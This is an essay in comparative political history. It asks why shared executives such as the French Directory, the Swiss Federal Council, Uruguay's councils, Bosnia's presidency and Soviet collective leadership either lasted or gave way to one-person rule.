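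Switzerland's shared executive has lasted since 1848 without a veto or a power of dissolution, so the lack of these powers can't be enough to destroy one. The French system had worked, if badly, for almost two years before Fructidor. The three directors could have waited for the next election in 1798. They had some reason not to, because Jean-Charles Pichegru, the new president of the Five Hundred, had been in contact with the exiled royal family. A restored king might well have punished men like Barras, who had voted to execute Louis XVI. But most of the deputies they removed were not conspirators, and they could have legally prosecuted the few who were.

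War is also a strong explanation, mainly because it made the directors depend on successful generals, who had loyal troops and public reputations that no director could match. France was not close to defeat when Bonaparte took over, since its armies had won important victories in Switzerland and Holland before he returned from Egypt.

Accounts of the Directory as hopelessly corrupt call for some caution. *Le Directoire* traces this image to the days just after Brumaire, when Bonaparte had good reason to encourage it.

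The constitution's design probably explains why disputes between the directors and the councils so often became crises. The coups better explain why so few people defended the constitution in 1799. By then the directors had twice overturned elections, once with soldiers, and in June 1799 the councils had forced out three directors in three days. Of the five directors in office on the morning of 18 Brumaire, Barras had helped lead the purge of 1797, and Gohier, Ducos and Moulin owed their seats to the June purge.

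## Shared executives in democracies: Switzerland and Uruguay since 1848

In 1798 French troops occupied Switzerland and set up a centralized republic under five directors, modeled on France's own Directory, which fell the next year. The Swiss legislature abolished its directory in January 1800, while one of the directors, Frédéric-César de La Harpe, was planning to suspend the legislature. Switzerland had no lasting shared national executive until 1848, when it created the Federal Council after a brief civil war between its member states, the cantons. The council still governs the country, and no member has come close to ruling alone.

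Uruguay twice tried an executive council like Switzerland's, with nine members instead of seven. A president overthrew the first in 1933, and voters abolished the second in 1966.

### How the Swiss Federal Council works

The 246 members of the two houses of the Swiss parliament meet together after each general election to choose the seven federal councillors for four-year terms. They fill one seat at a time by secret ballot. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *election federal council*, sitting councillors stand for re-election in order of seniority, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. In the first two rounds, members of parliament can vote for anyone eligible. From the third round, no new candidates may enter, and the last-placed candidate drops out each round until someone has a majority.

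Neither parliament nor the other six councillors can dismiss a member of the Swiss Federal Council mid-term. Members generally decide when to leave, according to the council's *federal council term of office and departure*. Since 1848 parliament has refused to re-elect only four of them. The latest was Christoph Blocher, the leading figure in the largest party, the Swiss People's Party. His opponents accused him of behaving like an opposition leader inside the government, and in 2007 parliament replaced him with Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a moderate whom their party had not nominated. Support from his six colleagues could not have kept Blocher in office, because the decision was parliament's.

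Under the constitution of the Swiss Confederation (1999), parliament elects one councillor as president for a single year and cannot re-elect that person for the following year. By custom the councillors take turns. The president chairs the council's meetings, represents the country and still runs a department, but has no authority over the other six councillors. In an urgent situation the president may order precautionary measures, which the council must then approve. A councillor who added powers to the presidency would have to hand them to a colleague when the one-year term ended.

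Each councillor heads one department, but all seven decide important matters together, and those who lose the vote are expected to defend the result in public. Four members must be present, a decision needs at least three votes, and the president's vote counts double in a tie. Three councillors can therefore bind all seven, but they cannot expel the other four or choose their successors, so the rule is less dangerous than the example of the French Directory might suggest.

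The Swiss constitution requires parliament to give the country's regions and language groups appropriate representation on the seven-member Federal Council. Since 1959 the parties have divided the seats under an informal agreement called the "magic formula". Three parties now hold two seats each and a fourth holds one, so no party has the four votes needed for a majority of the full council.

This balance between parties is fairly recent. The Radicals, ancestors of today's Liberals, held all seven seats until 1891 and a majority until 1943. The council did not come under one man's control in those years either, so the magic formula can't be what protected it.

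Switzerland has no supreme commander in peacetime. When it mobilizes on a large scale, parliament elects a general. The Federal Council can call up troops in an emergency, but it must summon parliament at once if it needs more than 4,000 soldiers or expects to keep them for over three weeks. The cantons run most of the police.

When the world wars began in 1914 and 1939, Parliament let the council govern largely by decree, and the council was slow to give up these powers. In 1949 voters narrowly approved an initiative to force a return to ordinary lawmaking. The seven members had kept emergency rule going too long, but they had exercised it as a group. The council can also act quickly. In March 2023 it used emergency law to push through the takeover of Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, in a single weekend.

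### Uruguay's divided executive, 1919–1933

Uruguay's two main parties, the Colorados and the Blancos, began as armies. Chasquetti, in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*, counts 23 presidents in the country's first forty years, only eight of whom took office constitutionally. Presidents appointed the political chief of each department, and these chiefs could fix local elections, so a president who appointed only his own people could keep his party in power indefinitely. One Colorado president tried this in 1868, and the Blancos went to war. The peace of 1872 included an unwritten promise to give the Blancos four of the thirteen departments. Later presidents broke the promise, and the parties fought again in 1897 and 1904.

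José Batlle y Ordóñez, the Colorado president who won the war of 1904, proposed in 1913 to replace the presidency with a nine-member committee inspired by Switzerland's. Voters would elect one member a year. Weinstein reports in *Uruguay, Colegiado* that Batlle hoped to reduce the instability and abuse of power he associated with presidents, while rivals in his own party suspected him of trying to prolong his dominance. His opponents won control of the constitutional convention, and the two sides compromised by keeping a president and putting a National Council of Administration beside him.

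The Spanish text of the constitution, *Cost. Uruguay 1918a spagnolo* (2025), divides the work between the president and the council. The council handled finance, education, public works, labor, industry and health. Its nine members served six years, and voters replaced three of them every two years. In each election the winning party took two of the three seats and the runner-up took one. Five members made a quorum. The chairman, who came from the winning list at the latest election, served for two years and had one vote. No member could give orders alone.

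The president had sole command of the army and navy. He appointed the ministers of war, the interior and foreign affairs, and could dismiss military and police personnel, including police chiefs, on his own authority. He chose each new police chief from three names the council proposed. The council had to ask him for any force it needed to carry out its decisions.

The council had more power than the president over economic policy. It had to ask his opinion on taxes, loans, trade and the budget, but six of its nine members could overrule him. A president therefore had no lawful way to run the economy against a united council majority, and the council could not defend itself if he used the police against it.

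For a decade this did not matter much. Batlle's followers chose unassertive candidates for president, and the Blancos won enough votes to make cooperation worthwhile. The Blanco leader, Luis Alberto de Herrera, became chairman of the council in 1925. Batlle died in 1929, and a more ambitious Colorado, Gabriel Terra, won the presidency the next year. Herrera got more votes than Terra, 41.5 percent to 40, but Uruguay added up the votes of all a party's candidates, and the Colorados together had 52 percent.

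### Terra's coup

Terra took office in March 1931, as the Depression reached Uruguay. Export prices plunged, and Britain began to restrict its meat purchases. The council imposed exchange controls and limits on imports, which angered ranchers and merchants. That year the Batllists also made what Uruguayans called the Pork Barrel Pact with a Blanco faction opposed to Herrera. Country Studies' *The Terra Era, 1931-38* says the pact created a state company with a monopoly on oil refining, which soon became a source of jobs for party supporters.

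Terra, a former member of the council, toured the country blaming it for the crisis and demanding a new constitution. Time magazine reported that he then favored either Switzerland's form of government or a chief executive with a cabinet elected by parliament. A lawful amendment needed two-thirds majorities in two successive legislatures, which the Batllists could easily prevent. Some party leaders refused to attend the meeting on reform that he called in June 1932. Herrera, whom the pact had left out, agreed to help Terra.

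On 31 March 1933 Terra dissolved the council and parliament. *The great depression in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay* (Gerona Morales and Sosa Clavijo, 2015) says that he directed the coup from the headquarters of the Montevideo fire brigade, and that only the police and firemen took part while the army stayed mostly neutral. *Gabriel Terra* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, says that one infantry company also took part and that six council members were briefly jailed. Baltasar Brum, a former president who sat on the council, killed himself that day. The capital's police chief was Terra's brother-in-law, Alfredo Baldomir. If Terra had followed the constitution in appointing him, the council had shortlisted him.

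The army's neutrality probably helped Terra more than a few extra companies of soldiers would have. Gerona Morales and Sosa Clavijo cite the historian Benjamín Nahum, who thinks most officers were Colorados hostile to the Batllists and probably favored the coup. Terra was also the officers' lawful commander, so the council had no legal authority to deploy the army against him.

Terra did not achieve one-person rule as Napoleon had. He deported opponents and censored the press, and the constitution of 1934 transferred the council's powers to the president. But he depended on Herrera, and the same constitution divided the Senate equally between their two factions. Terra began another term despite a ban on re-election, but he left office in 1938, and Baldomir was elected to succeed him.

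Gerona Morales and Sosa Clavijo draw on the economic historian Henry Finch for evidence against Terra's charge that the council was incompetent. The council had followed a strict budget policy, and public employment did not jump after the pact. Terra kept its controls on foreign trade in modified form, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that its policies were ruining the country. The Depression also helped bring down the governments of Argentina and Brazil in 1930, though both had a single president. Still, Uruguay's divided executive made the crisis easier to exploit, because Terra could campaign against his own government's economic policy while commanding its police.

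### The council of 1952–1967

Uruguay returned to a full presidential system in 1942 and to a council in 1952, the second time mainly because of political rivalry. Batlle's nephew, Luis Batlle Berres, had become the most popular Colorado, and his faction won the presidential election of 1950 by a wide margin. Batlle's sons felt that their cousin was pushing them aside. Herrera had lost another election and no longer expected to win the presidency. In July 1951 Herrera and Batlle's sons agreed to abolish the office. Batlle Berres could not stop the proposal and eventually supported it. In December, 54 percent of voters approved the change, on a turnout of less than half.

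This time the nine-member National Council of Government held all executive power, including command of the armed forces, and there was no separate president. The winning party took six seats and the runner-up three. Leading members of the majority took one-year turns as chair.

The party with six of the nine seats could lose one vote and still have a majority, but if two of its members joined the three from the other party, they could outvote the remaining four. Both parties consisted of factions that competed against each other in elections, so a council with a clear nominal majority could easily stall. The three minority members could not block a united majority, but they could observe its decisions and object from inside the council.

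Uruguay's economy stagnated from the mid-1950s. In 1958 the Blancos won control of the executive for the first time in 93 years, and many people expected great changes. Weinstein reports that policy shifted very little, because the two parties shared so much of the state and because the government needed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. The Blancos narrowly won again in 1962, while inflation and unrest grew.

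Uruguayan voters rejected two attempts to restore a single president before accepting a third. In 1958 two proposals got 38 percent between them, and in 1962 another got 17 percent. On 27 November 1966 voters chose among four proposals, each of which included a single president. The one drafted by parliament won 786,987 of 1,231,762 votes, about 64 percent. The other three shared 21 percent, and 182,345 voters, 15 percent, rejected all four. The council handed power to an elected president in March 1967.

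### Was the council to blame?

Critics of the council said it decided slowly and that nobody could tell who was responsible for the results. The second complaint is probably stronger. Voters who disliked a policy in 1962 could blame the majority faction, its rivals in the same party, the minority members or the boards of state companies, on which both parties also had seats. A new governing party had changed little after the 1958 election, so it made sense to replace the council system.

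Uruguay's council governed through a long economic decline, and its critics could not show that a president would have done better. Chasquetti calls it one of the boldest innovations in Latin American constitutional history and notes that its reputation for inefficiency buried it. Weinstein blames political leadership for the failures of both periods. He points out that Uruguay got a mild dictatorship after abolishing its first council and drifted into military government after abolishing its second. Prices more than doubled in 1967, the first year under a single president. In June 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry closed parliament with the army's support.

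This is good evidence that the council did not cause the economic decline, but weaker evidence that keeping it would have prevented the coup of 1973. By then the army had been fighting an urban guerrilla movement and had become an independent political force. It might have removed nine councillors as easily as it later removed Bordaberry.

### Deadlock without a strongman in Bosnia

Critics of shared executives usually object that they will deadlock and that people will then turn to someone who can act alone. Uruguay's voters did roughly that in 1966, but in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where deadlock has been far worse and has lasted much longer, no member of the presidency has taken over.

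The 1995 Dayton peace agreement gave Bosnia and Herzegovina a three-member presidency. Voters in one half of the country elect a Bosniak and a Croat, and voters in the other half, Republika Srpska, elect a Serb. The chair rotates every eight months. Two members can pass most decisions, but the third has three days to declare that a decision damages a vital interest of their half of the country. If two-thirds of the relevant regional legislators agree with the objection within ten days, the decision has no effect. After the election of October 2018, a dispute over relations with NATO helped delay a new national government for about fourteen months.

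Each member of Bosnia's presidency has a separate electorate, and none could expect the other two groups to obey him. Foreign supervision probably matters just as much. Peacekeepers have stayed in the country since the war, and from 1997 an international High Representative could impose laws and dismiss elected officials. Ambitious politicians could also build personal power elsewhere. Milorad Dodik, the Serb member from 2018 to 2022, dominated Republika Srpska for years and threatened to make it secede, which was more realistic than trying to rule the whole country.

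### What the surviving councils have in common

| Body | Who chooses members | Chair's term | Who commands the armed forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Federal Council, since 1848 | Parliament | One year | The council jointly; in a large mobilization, a general whom parliament elects | Still governs |
| Uruguay, 1919–1933 | Voters | Two years | A separately elected president | President's coup |
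| Uruguay, 1952–1967 | Voters | One year | The council jointly | Abolished by popular vote |
| Bosnia's presidency, since 1996 | Voters, by ethnic group and territory | Eight months | The three members jointly | Still governs, often deadlocked |

In all four cases outsiders chose the members, so nobody could pack the body by filling vacancies with dependents. This did not save Uruguay's council in 1933, but it may explain why Terra, unable to change the council's votes from within, had to attack it openly with the police.

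Parties also faced real competition in all four, and in 1933 that competition helped the coup. Herrera led the largest opposition faction and preferred an alliance with the president to more years outside the Batllists' pact. Competition protects a shared executive only if the losing side expects to do better under the existing rules than by helping someone break them.

Switzerland and Uruguay provide little evidence that courts protect shared executives. Switzerland's highest court cannot strike down federal laws, and the country relies on parliament and referendums instead. Uruguay's constitution sent disputes between the president and the council to parliament, which President Terra closed.

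All the bodies in the table have weak chairs. This did little to protect Uruguay's council in 1933, when the threat came from a president outside it, or the French directors.

The clearest difference between the council that fell to a coup and the other three is who controlled the police and army. I am less confident in this explanation because Terra differed from a councillor in other ways too. He had his own national mandate, a crisis he could blame on someone else and the support of the opposition leader. Denying council members command of soldiers also does not help much if one popular commander has it instead, as Bonaparte did in 1799.

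Four bodies are too few to separate five possible causes, especially since two of them belong to the same country and a third has operated under foreign supervision. Switzerland's 26 cantons provide more examples. All have executives of several members, usually five or seven, and none has fallen under one-person rule. But no canton has an army, and the federal government would intervene if someone seized power in one, so we can't learn from the cantons what would happen to a shared executive whose members had to protect it themselves.

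## Soviet collective leadership after Stalin, 1953–1982

Between 1922 and 1929 Joseph Stalin defeated several better-known colleagues, including Leon Trotsky, the organizer of the Red Army. Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922 and ran its secretariat, which placed officials in party jobs across the country. In the usual account, those officials supported him in return with their votes at party congresses. Harris (2009) calls the sources of Stalin's power "much described and little studied". His membership of the party's Central Committee, which dated from 1912, was another advantage. *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship* points out that he also held other strategic posts before 1922 and still needed many years to become sole ruler. When he died in March 1953, his successors agreed that nobody should hold all his offices again, but they misjudged which office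 mattered most.

### The division of posts in 1953

On the day Stalin died, Georgy Malenkov became premier and so held the top jobs in both the government and the party, where he was senior secretary. Lavrenty Beria took charge of the police, Vyacheslav Molotov of foreign affairs and Nikolai Bulganin of defense. The new leaders cut the Presidium (the Politburo's name from 1952 to 1966) from twenty-five full members to ten. Nine days later, Malenkov's colleagues made him give up his place in the secretariat. This left Nikita Khrushchev, who had no ministry, as the senior secretary, and in September the Central Committee gave him the title of first secretary.

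Malenkov kept the premiership and probably thought it was the better job. Lenin and Stalin had both held it, and *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022) reports that people saw it as the most important position in the country. Stalin had also stopped using the title of general secretary in the 1930s, and the power struggles that the secretariat had helped him win were a quarter of a century in the past.

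After Stalin's death, his successors shared power for a while. They had Beria arrested in June 1953, and a colleague remembered Malenkov running meetings as if he had no more authority than anyone else. In 1954, Chinese officials asked a visiting Soviet delegation who the top Soviet leader was, and the delegation replied "collective leadership".

### How appointments became votes

Khrushchev used the secretariat much as Stalin had. Between March 1953 and February 1956, according to Torigian, he replaced 45 of the 84 first secretaries who ran the republics and regions directly under the Central Committee. He also gave regional party committees more say over budgets and staff, so the officials who kept their posts also had a reason to support him.

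Such appointments turned into votes through what the historian Robert Daniels called the "circular flow of power". The leader's secretariat chose the first secretary of a region, who controlled the region's choice of delegates to the next party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, normally from a list the leadership had prepared, and many regional first secretaries got seats on it. The Central Committee then elected the Presidium and the party leader. At each stage, most voters owed their jobs to someone they were voting for. Mark Kramer, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, concludes that Central Committee members had a built-in, self-interested reason to be loyal.

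A new regional secretary could not vote in the Central Committee until a congress elected him to it, so appointments took time to affect the leader's position. Khrushchev had replaced more than half of the regional secretaries by the time the Twentieth Congress met in February 1956. About two-fifths of the full members that the congress elected to the Central Committee were new.

By then Khrushchev had removed his main rival, Malenkov. In August 1953 Malenkov had promised more food and consumer goods and lower farm taxes, and he became so popular that peasants named overfull glasses of moonshine after him. In January 1955 a colleague accused him of "succumbing to parliamentary popularity", and in February he lost the premiership. The official complaint was that his program threatened heavy industry. Bohlen (1962), a CIA analyst, noted in *Khrushchev and the "Anti-Party Group"* that Anastas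 Mikoyan had also wanted more consumer goods but kept his post.

Molotov helped bring Malenkov down and later regretted it. He and Kliment Voroshilov, the head of state, had wanted Khrushchev to become premier as well as party leader, which would have recombined the two jobs they had worked to separate. The Presidium chose Bulganin instead. In July 1955, Khrushchev had the Central Committee condemn Molotov's views on Yugoslavia. Malenkov, demoted five months earlier, joined the attack. Molotov lost the foreign ministry in 1956, and Lazar Kaganovich, another of Stalin's old lieutenants, lost much of his influence over industry.

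Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich could probably have stopped Khrushchev in 1955 if they had worked together. Each seems to have thought that he would benefit from another's fall, or at least that he would not be next.

### June 1957: the Presidium against the Central Committee

By the spring of 1957 most of the Presidium had turned against Khrushchev. Torigian argues that they objected mainly to how he treated them, and that their policy differences with him were small. On 19 May Khrushchev criticized Molotov in front of a group of intellectuals, many of them not party members. Even Mikoyan, who sided with Khrushchev in the crisis, thought this was a critical moment. Khrushchev's opponents wanted Presidium members to take turns chairing its meetings. Malenkov later said the danger was how much power the first secretary had, whoever held the post.

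Mikhail Pervukhin and Maksim Saburov, who both managed industry, also had jobs to protect. According to the encyclopedia article *Anti-Party Group*, Khrushchev's plan to reorganize the economy threatened their positions.

In *'She Saved Him'*, Brown (2025) reconstructs the crisis from the records of the Central Committee meeting that followed. Over lunch on Tuesday, 18 June, Khrushchev's opponents pressed him to call an unscheduled Presidium meeting that afternoon, supposedly to settle the speeches for Leningrad's 250th anniversary. Two of his supporters were out of town. Of the full members present, six opposed him and only Mikoyan supported him.

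Khrushchev's opponents planned to finish that day, but he and Mikoyan insisted on waiting for the absent members, and several people had to leave for a diplomatic reception. The eleven full members eventually split seven to four against Khrushchev. Bulganin, Malenkov, Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov, Pervukhin and Saburov wanted him out, while Mikoyan, Mikhail Suslov and Aleksei Kirichenko supported him. Six of the seven candidate members, who could speak but not vote, also backed him.

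In Brown's account, Khrushchev's allies kept getting the Presidium's formal vote on his dismissal postponed, though historians often describe a vote of seven to four to dismiss him. Nobody took official minutes. Mikoyan later wrote that the Presidium had already "effectively dismissed him". The delay mattered because Khrushchev would have had a majority if two members had changed their minds, and it gave his supporters time to reach people outside the room.

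Khrushchev argued that the Central Committee had elected him and that only it could remove him. He was formally right, but in practice the Presidium chose its own leader, and his opponents had good reason to expect the Central Committee to approve whatever they decided. The committee had met only six times in the last twelve years of Stalin's life, for a total of ten days. Kramer found in its records that even in the 1950s, officials sometimes drafted its resolutions days in advance with the words "adopted unanimously" already in the text.

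The party secretaries did most of the organizing. Ekaterina Furtseva, the only woman in the leadership, was a Central Committee secretary, a candidate member of the Presidium and the head of the Moscow party. She could therefore follow the argument inside and telephone the people who needed to know. Western writers later reported that she also spoke for up to six hours to delay the proceedings. The army and the secret police helped bring Central Committee members to Moscow. On Friday about twenty of them, led by Nikolai Ignatov, the party chief of the Gorky region, got into the Presidium's meeting and demanded a full session of the Central Committee, and the majority gave in.

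The Central Committee met from 22 to 29 June and reversed the Presidium's decision. It expelled Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich from both the Presidium and the Central Committee, along with Dmitri Shepilov, the one candidate member who had joined them. Everyone voted for the resolution except Molotov, who abstained. The decree, published in English by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History as *Khrushchev Expels the 'Anti-Party Group'* (1957), describes an "anti-party group" formed inside the Presidium but does not reveal that the group had been a majority. Bulganin and Voroshilov kept their seats for the time being, which helped to hide this.

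Khrushchev then enlarged the Presidium to fifteen full members and promoted several people who had defended him, including Furtseva and Leonid Brezhnev. In March 1958 he also replaced Bulganin as premier, so one man again led both the party and the government, five years after the posts had been divided.

### Did his appointments decide the outcome?

Khrushchev had chosen many of the people who saved him, but the result may not have been certain. Kramer thinks Khrushchev knew that the Central Committee would support him. David Wolff, introducing the same bulletin, writes that the outcome was far from certain before the session opened, and Brown sees signs in the order of speakers that Khrushchev's side still felt unsure of it. The hostile speakers faced long interruptions from the floor. Most of the people Khrushchev was about to promote spoke late, perhaps because he did not want to appear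 to be packing the leadership with supporters.

Torigian has a more basic doubt about Khrushchev's popularity. Many Central Committee members were ministers and other officials in Moscow, and his economic reform would have moved some of them to the provinces. In March 1957 Molotov sent the whole committee a memorandum against the details of the reform. This was very unusual, and he would hardly have done it unless he expected some sympathy. Kirichenko, one of Khrushchev's supporters, acknowledged at the June session that Khrushchev's opponents had been counting on these officials.

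The appointments probably gave Khrushchev a large block of votes in the Central Committee, but he first had to get the question moved there from the Presidium. Under the usual practice, the Presidium would have decided and he would have lost, even with the same friends in the same regional offices. His opponents made the move easier because, despite holding a Presidium majority for three days, they let people who had no vote there arrange it.

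That autumn, a recent American ambassador to Moscow concluded that the affair had proved collective leadership was real. This was true in the week of 18 June, when a majority could still threaten the leader, but after that majority lost, its members had no safe way to try again.

### Why the Central Committee let him fall in 1964

On 14 October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev without a debate. Officially, he retired because of his age and health. He had shaped this committee even more than the one that rescued him, since only about half of the full members elected in 1956 had won re-election in 1961. His influence over appointments did not guarantee the members' loyalty.

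But Khrushchev had made his appointees afraid for their jobs. New party rules in 1961 required each election to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee, a third of every regional committee and half of every district committee. In 1962 he split most regional party organizations into separate industrial and agricultural halves, so a first secretary who had run a whole region now shared it with a rival. *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964* (1964), an American assessment written the month he was removed, says the split had left the Central Committee in a state of uncertainty. It found no foreign policy dispute serious enough to explain his removal.

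An official who owes his job to a leader has reason to support him only while he expects to keep that job or get a better one. A regional secretary who might lose his seat at the next congress therefore had little reason to support Khrushchev, despite his past favors.

As premier and party leader, Khrushchev traveled constantly, and from 1963 he let Brezhnev and Nikolai Podgorny handle much of the secretariat's work, including many of the contacts with regional officials. The secretaries had telephoned Central Committee members on his behalf in 1957, but in 1964 Brezhnev and Podgorny sounded members out about removing him, some of them months in advance.

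Few of Khrushchev's defenders from 1957 were left. Kirichenko had lost his place on the Presidium in 1960, and Furtseva and Ignatov had lost theirs in 1961. Ignatov, who had led the delegation that rescued Khrushchev, now helped recruit people for the plot against him. Suslov read out the charges to the Central Committee. Mikoyan suggested letting Khrushchev stay on as premier, but found no support.

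The plotters called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea on 13 October 1964, and almost the whole Presidium spoke against him. When the Central Committee met the next day, its members already knew what was coming. The secret police also backed the plotters, so Khrushchev had no other body to appeal to, and he agreed to resign.

Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev's fall was not inevitable, because he could have taken countermeasures and the plotters themselves thought they were running a serious risk. Khrushchev had received a warning through his son some weeks before his removal but did little about it. The officials' grievances explain why the Central Committee was willing to remove him, but not why it happened that October or why he made it so easy.

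### The Brezhnev settlement

The Central Committee made Brezhnev first secretary and Aleksei Kosygin premier. It also decided that one person should no longer hold both posts. A later Central Committee could have reversed that decision by an ordinary vote.

The new leaders gave the officials who had supported them what they wanted. In November 1964 they reunited the divided regional committees. In 1966 a party congress abolished the compulsory turnover introduced in 1961 and restored the old names of Politburo and general secretary. Brezhnev called the policy "trust in cadres", meaning that officials who did their work and caused no trouble could expect to keep their posts. About four-fifths of the full members of the Central Committee won re-election in 1966, and the proportion stayed close to that for the rest of Brezhnev's life.

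Officials' job security made the leader safer, since few of them had any reason to risk backing a new one. It also slowed the circular flow of power, because a first secretary who rarely dismisses anyone has fewer vacancies to fill with his own people. Brezhnev had to wait for deaths and retirements, add new seats or move one rival at a time.

Brezhnev moved colleagues to other posts, added allies to the Politburo and removed members who disagreed with him. Podgorny became head of state in December 1965, a prestigious job that took him out of the secretariat. Aleksandr Shelepin, an ambitious former head of the secret police, was sent to run the trade unions in 1967. At the congress of 1971, the Politburo grew from eleven full members to fifteen, and at least two of the four newcomers were Brezhnev's old associates. Gennady Voronov and Petro Shelest, who had disagreed with him, lost their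 seats in 1973. No one went to prison, and the men he demoted usually received another post or a pension.

Enlarging the Politburo was a gentler way to gain a majority than dismissing members. A leader with five reliable votes out of eleven is one short of a majority. If he adds four seats and fills them with dependents, he has nine votes out of fifteen.

The two top posts stayed separate, but this protected Kosygin less and less. In the early years he had his own authority over the economy and often spoke for the country abroad. He met the American president, Lyndon Johnson, in 1967, but when Richard Nixon came to Moscow in 1972, Brezhnev received him. The rule also barred Brezhnev only from the premiership. In 1977 he pushed Podgorny out and became head of state himself, and when Kosygin retired in 1980, the premiership went to Nikolai Tikhonov, another old associate of Brezhnev's.

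### How collective was Brezhnev's rule?

Most of the evidence that collective leadership lasted concerns daily practice. Foreign officials noticed that Brezhnev wanted to consult the Politburo before answering an unexpected proposal. A CIA study of the Politburo discusses Kosygin's independence and cases of outright obstruction, as well as Brezhnev's role in settling differences. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's data show Brezhnev taking no steps toward personal control.

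Whether Brezhnev established one-person rule depends partly on how it is measured. He gained much power by promoting and reassigning officials, and by the late 1970s nobody on the Politburo was his equal. He had made himself a marshal, and party speakers praised him more lavishly than they had ever praised Khrushchev. Nearly all of his 1964 rivals were gone.

According to *The USSR Oligarchy or Dictatorship*, collective rule lasted five to seven years after Lenin, Stalin and Khrushchev each time, while a dictatorship became harder to impose. Brezhnev's first years fit this pattern fairly well, since he was clearly the leading figure by about 1970. He then took another seven years to become head of state and ten to make his own man premier. Stalin had taken less than a decade to go from defeating his last organized opponents to killing many of his colleagues.

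On balance, this was a mild form of personalization. In Gill's terms, Brezhnev was predominant, because he was by far the strongest member but usually worked through the group. He might have become dominant if his health had not begun to fail in the mid-1970s, just as his last serious rivals were leaving.

Brezhnev's decline also changed who made decisions. In December 1979 a few men around him, chiefly secret police head Yuri Andropov, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, decided to send troops into Afghanistan. Brezhnev agreed, and other Politburo members added their signatures later. The full Politburo had lost control of a major decision to an inner group rather than to one man.

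Officials' desire to keep their jobs seems to have done more to stop Brezhnev from going further than the separation of posts did. They had seen what Stalin did to their predecessors and what Khrushchev's reorganizations did to their own careers, and a leader who threatened them again would have given his colleagues an easy way to recruit supporters. The separation of posts, which is sometimes given as the reason, probably helped a little by keeping an experienced administrator in a senior job with his own staff. Because their jobs were secure, the same officials grew old in office. The average age in the Politburo was around seventy by the early 1980s, and no one tried to retire a leader who could no longer do a full day's work.

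Brezhnev never gained control over the succession. In his last years he promoted Konstantin Chernenko, his closest aide, and many people expected Chernenko to succeed him. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, the Politburo chose Andropov instead.

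## Who controlled the police and the army in Soviet and Chinese succession struggles, 1953–1976

Four struggles in the Soviet Union and China between 1953 and 1976 are good tests of the view that, under collective leadership, whoever commands the secret police, the leaders' guards and the army decides who rules, and votes only confirm the result. Careers like Yuri Andropov's lend support to this view, since he had recently spent fifteen years running the KGB, the Soviet secret police, when he succeeded Brezhnev in 1982. Armed men or their commanders played an important part in all four struggles. But Lavrenty Beria, who headed the police in 1953, lost, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who helped Khrushchev win in June 1957, lost his own post that October.

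### Torigian's argument

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian tests two models of succession struggles. In the "economic" model, senior officials support whoever offers them the best jobs or policies, everyone knows which group has the right to choose the leader, and soldiers and police enforce that group's decision. He draws this model largely from the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, who argue that rulers survive by rewarding the people whose support they need. Daniels's circular flow of power, in which officials vote for the leader who appointed them, is a version of the same idea.

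Torigian prefers what he calls the "authority" model. Party rules were ambiguous, and no neutral court or police force would enforce them. As a result, personal prestige, old grudges and incriminating documents mattered more than policy. It also meant that rivals fought over which body got to decide, and the armed services could choose whose orders to obey. He describes this as a "knife fight with weird rules", but he thinks the rules still had some force. Winners avoided breaking them more than they had to, losers usually accepted defeat rather than split the party, and generals did not overthrow a united civilian leadership.

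For the Soviet cases, Torigian uses Central Committee transcripts, Brezhnev's rough notes from June 1957 and the memoirs of Ivan Serov, who headed the KGB at the time. For China he relies more on provincial documents, memoirs and the work of party historians. Many of these witnesses had reason to justify their own actions. Nobody has found an official transcript of the meeting that ousted Beria.

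### Beria's arrest, June 1953

After Stalin's death, Beria took over an enlarged interior ministry that included the secret police. He still lost the succession struggle, which suggests that favors and popular policies did not decide these contests. He had freed Molotov's wife from prison, cleared the name of Kaganovich's dead brother and banned torture. His views on most questions, including the future of East Germany, seem to have been close to those of his colleagues.

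Beria's colleagues were afraid of his files and his police. Torigian reports that Beria had arrested an investigator who could incriminate Malenkov and Khrushchev, and that other leaders thought he was listening to their conversations. Beria had also threatened to remove Bulganin as defense minister, which alarmed Mikoyan. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup.

Even the other leaders' bodyguards worked for Beria. In the memoir extracts in Time's *Khrushchev*, Khrushchev recalls that Beria's men would be sitting in the next room and could easily arrest those plotting against Beria. CIA analysts trying to date Beria's fall thought it almost impossible that anyone could have arranged his arrest while he was in Moscow.

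The plotters turned to the army, whose officers had suffered badly under Stalin's secret police. One marshal apparently refused to help. Kirill Moskalenko, an air-defense commander, agreed, as did Zhukov and several others. The commander of the Moscow military region, Pavel Artemyev, was a former police commander who supported Beria, so Zhukov suggested an exercise in Kalinin to get Artemyev out of the city. Moskalenko took Artemyev's place.

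On 26 June the Presidium met in the Kremlin while the officers waited nearby. It is unclear whether the members voted before Beria's arrest. In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that Malenkov lost his nerve and pressed a secret button to summon the officers before a formal vote. But he told an adviser that everyone raised their hands and that he gave the order himself. Malenkov's draft speech proposed only to demote Beria and put him in charge of the oil industry, and Mikoyan later claimed that this was all he had agreed to. When the officers came in, several members jumped from their seats, and Zhukov had to calm them down.

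Around midnight, thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards around the building where Moskalenko was holding Beria. They drove Beria to a Moscow garrison, and the army later moved him to an underground bunker. Moskalenko stationed two tank divisions in the capital, troops surrounded the interior ministry's buildings, and the police did not try to rescue their chief.

The Central Committee met on 2 July and endorsed the arrest. Party rules gave Beria the right to be present when his conduct was discussed, but the leaders kept him away. They also replaced the chief prosecutor and put Moskalenko, who had arrested Beria, on the court that tried him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*, the secret trial lasted six days and Beria was executed in December. No account of the arrest appeared publicly in the Soviet Union until 1988.

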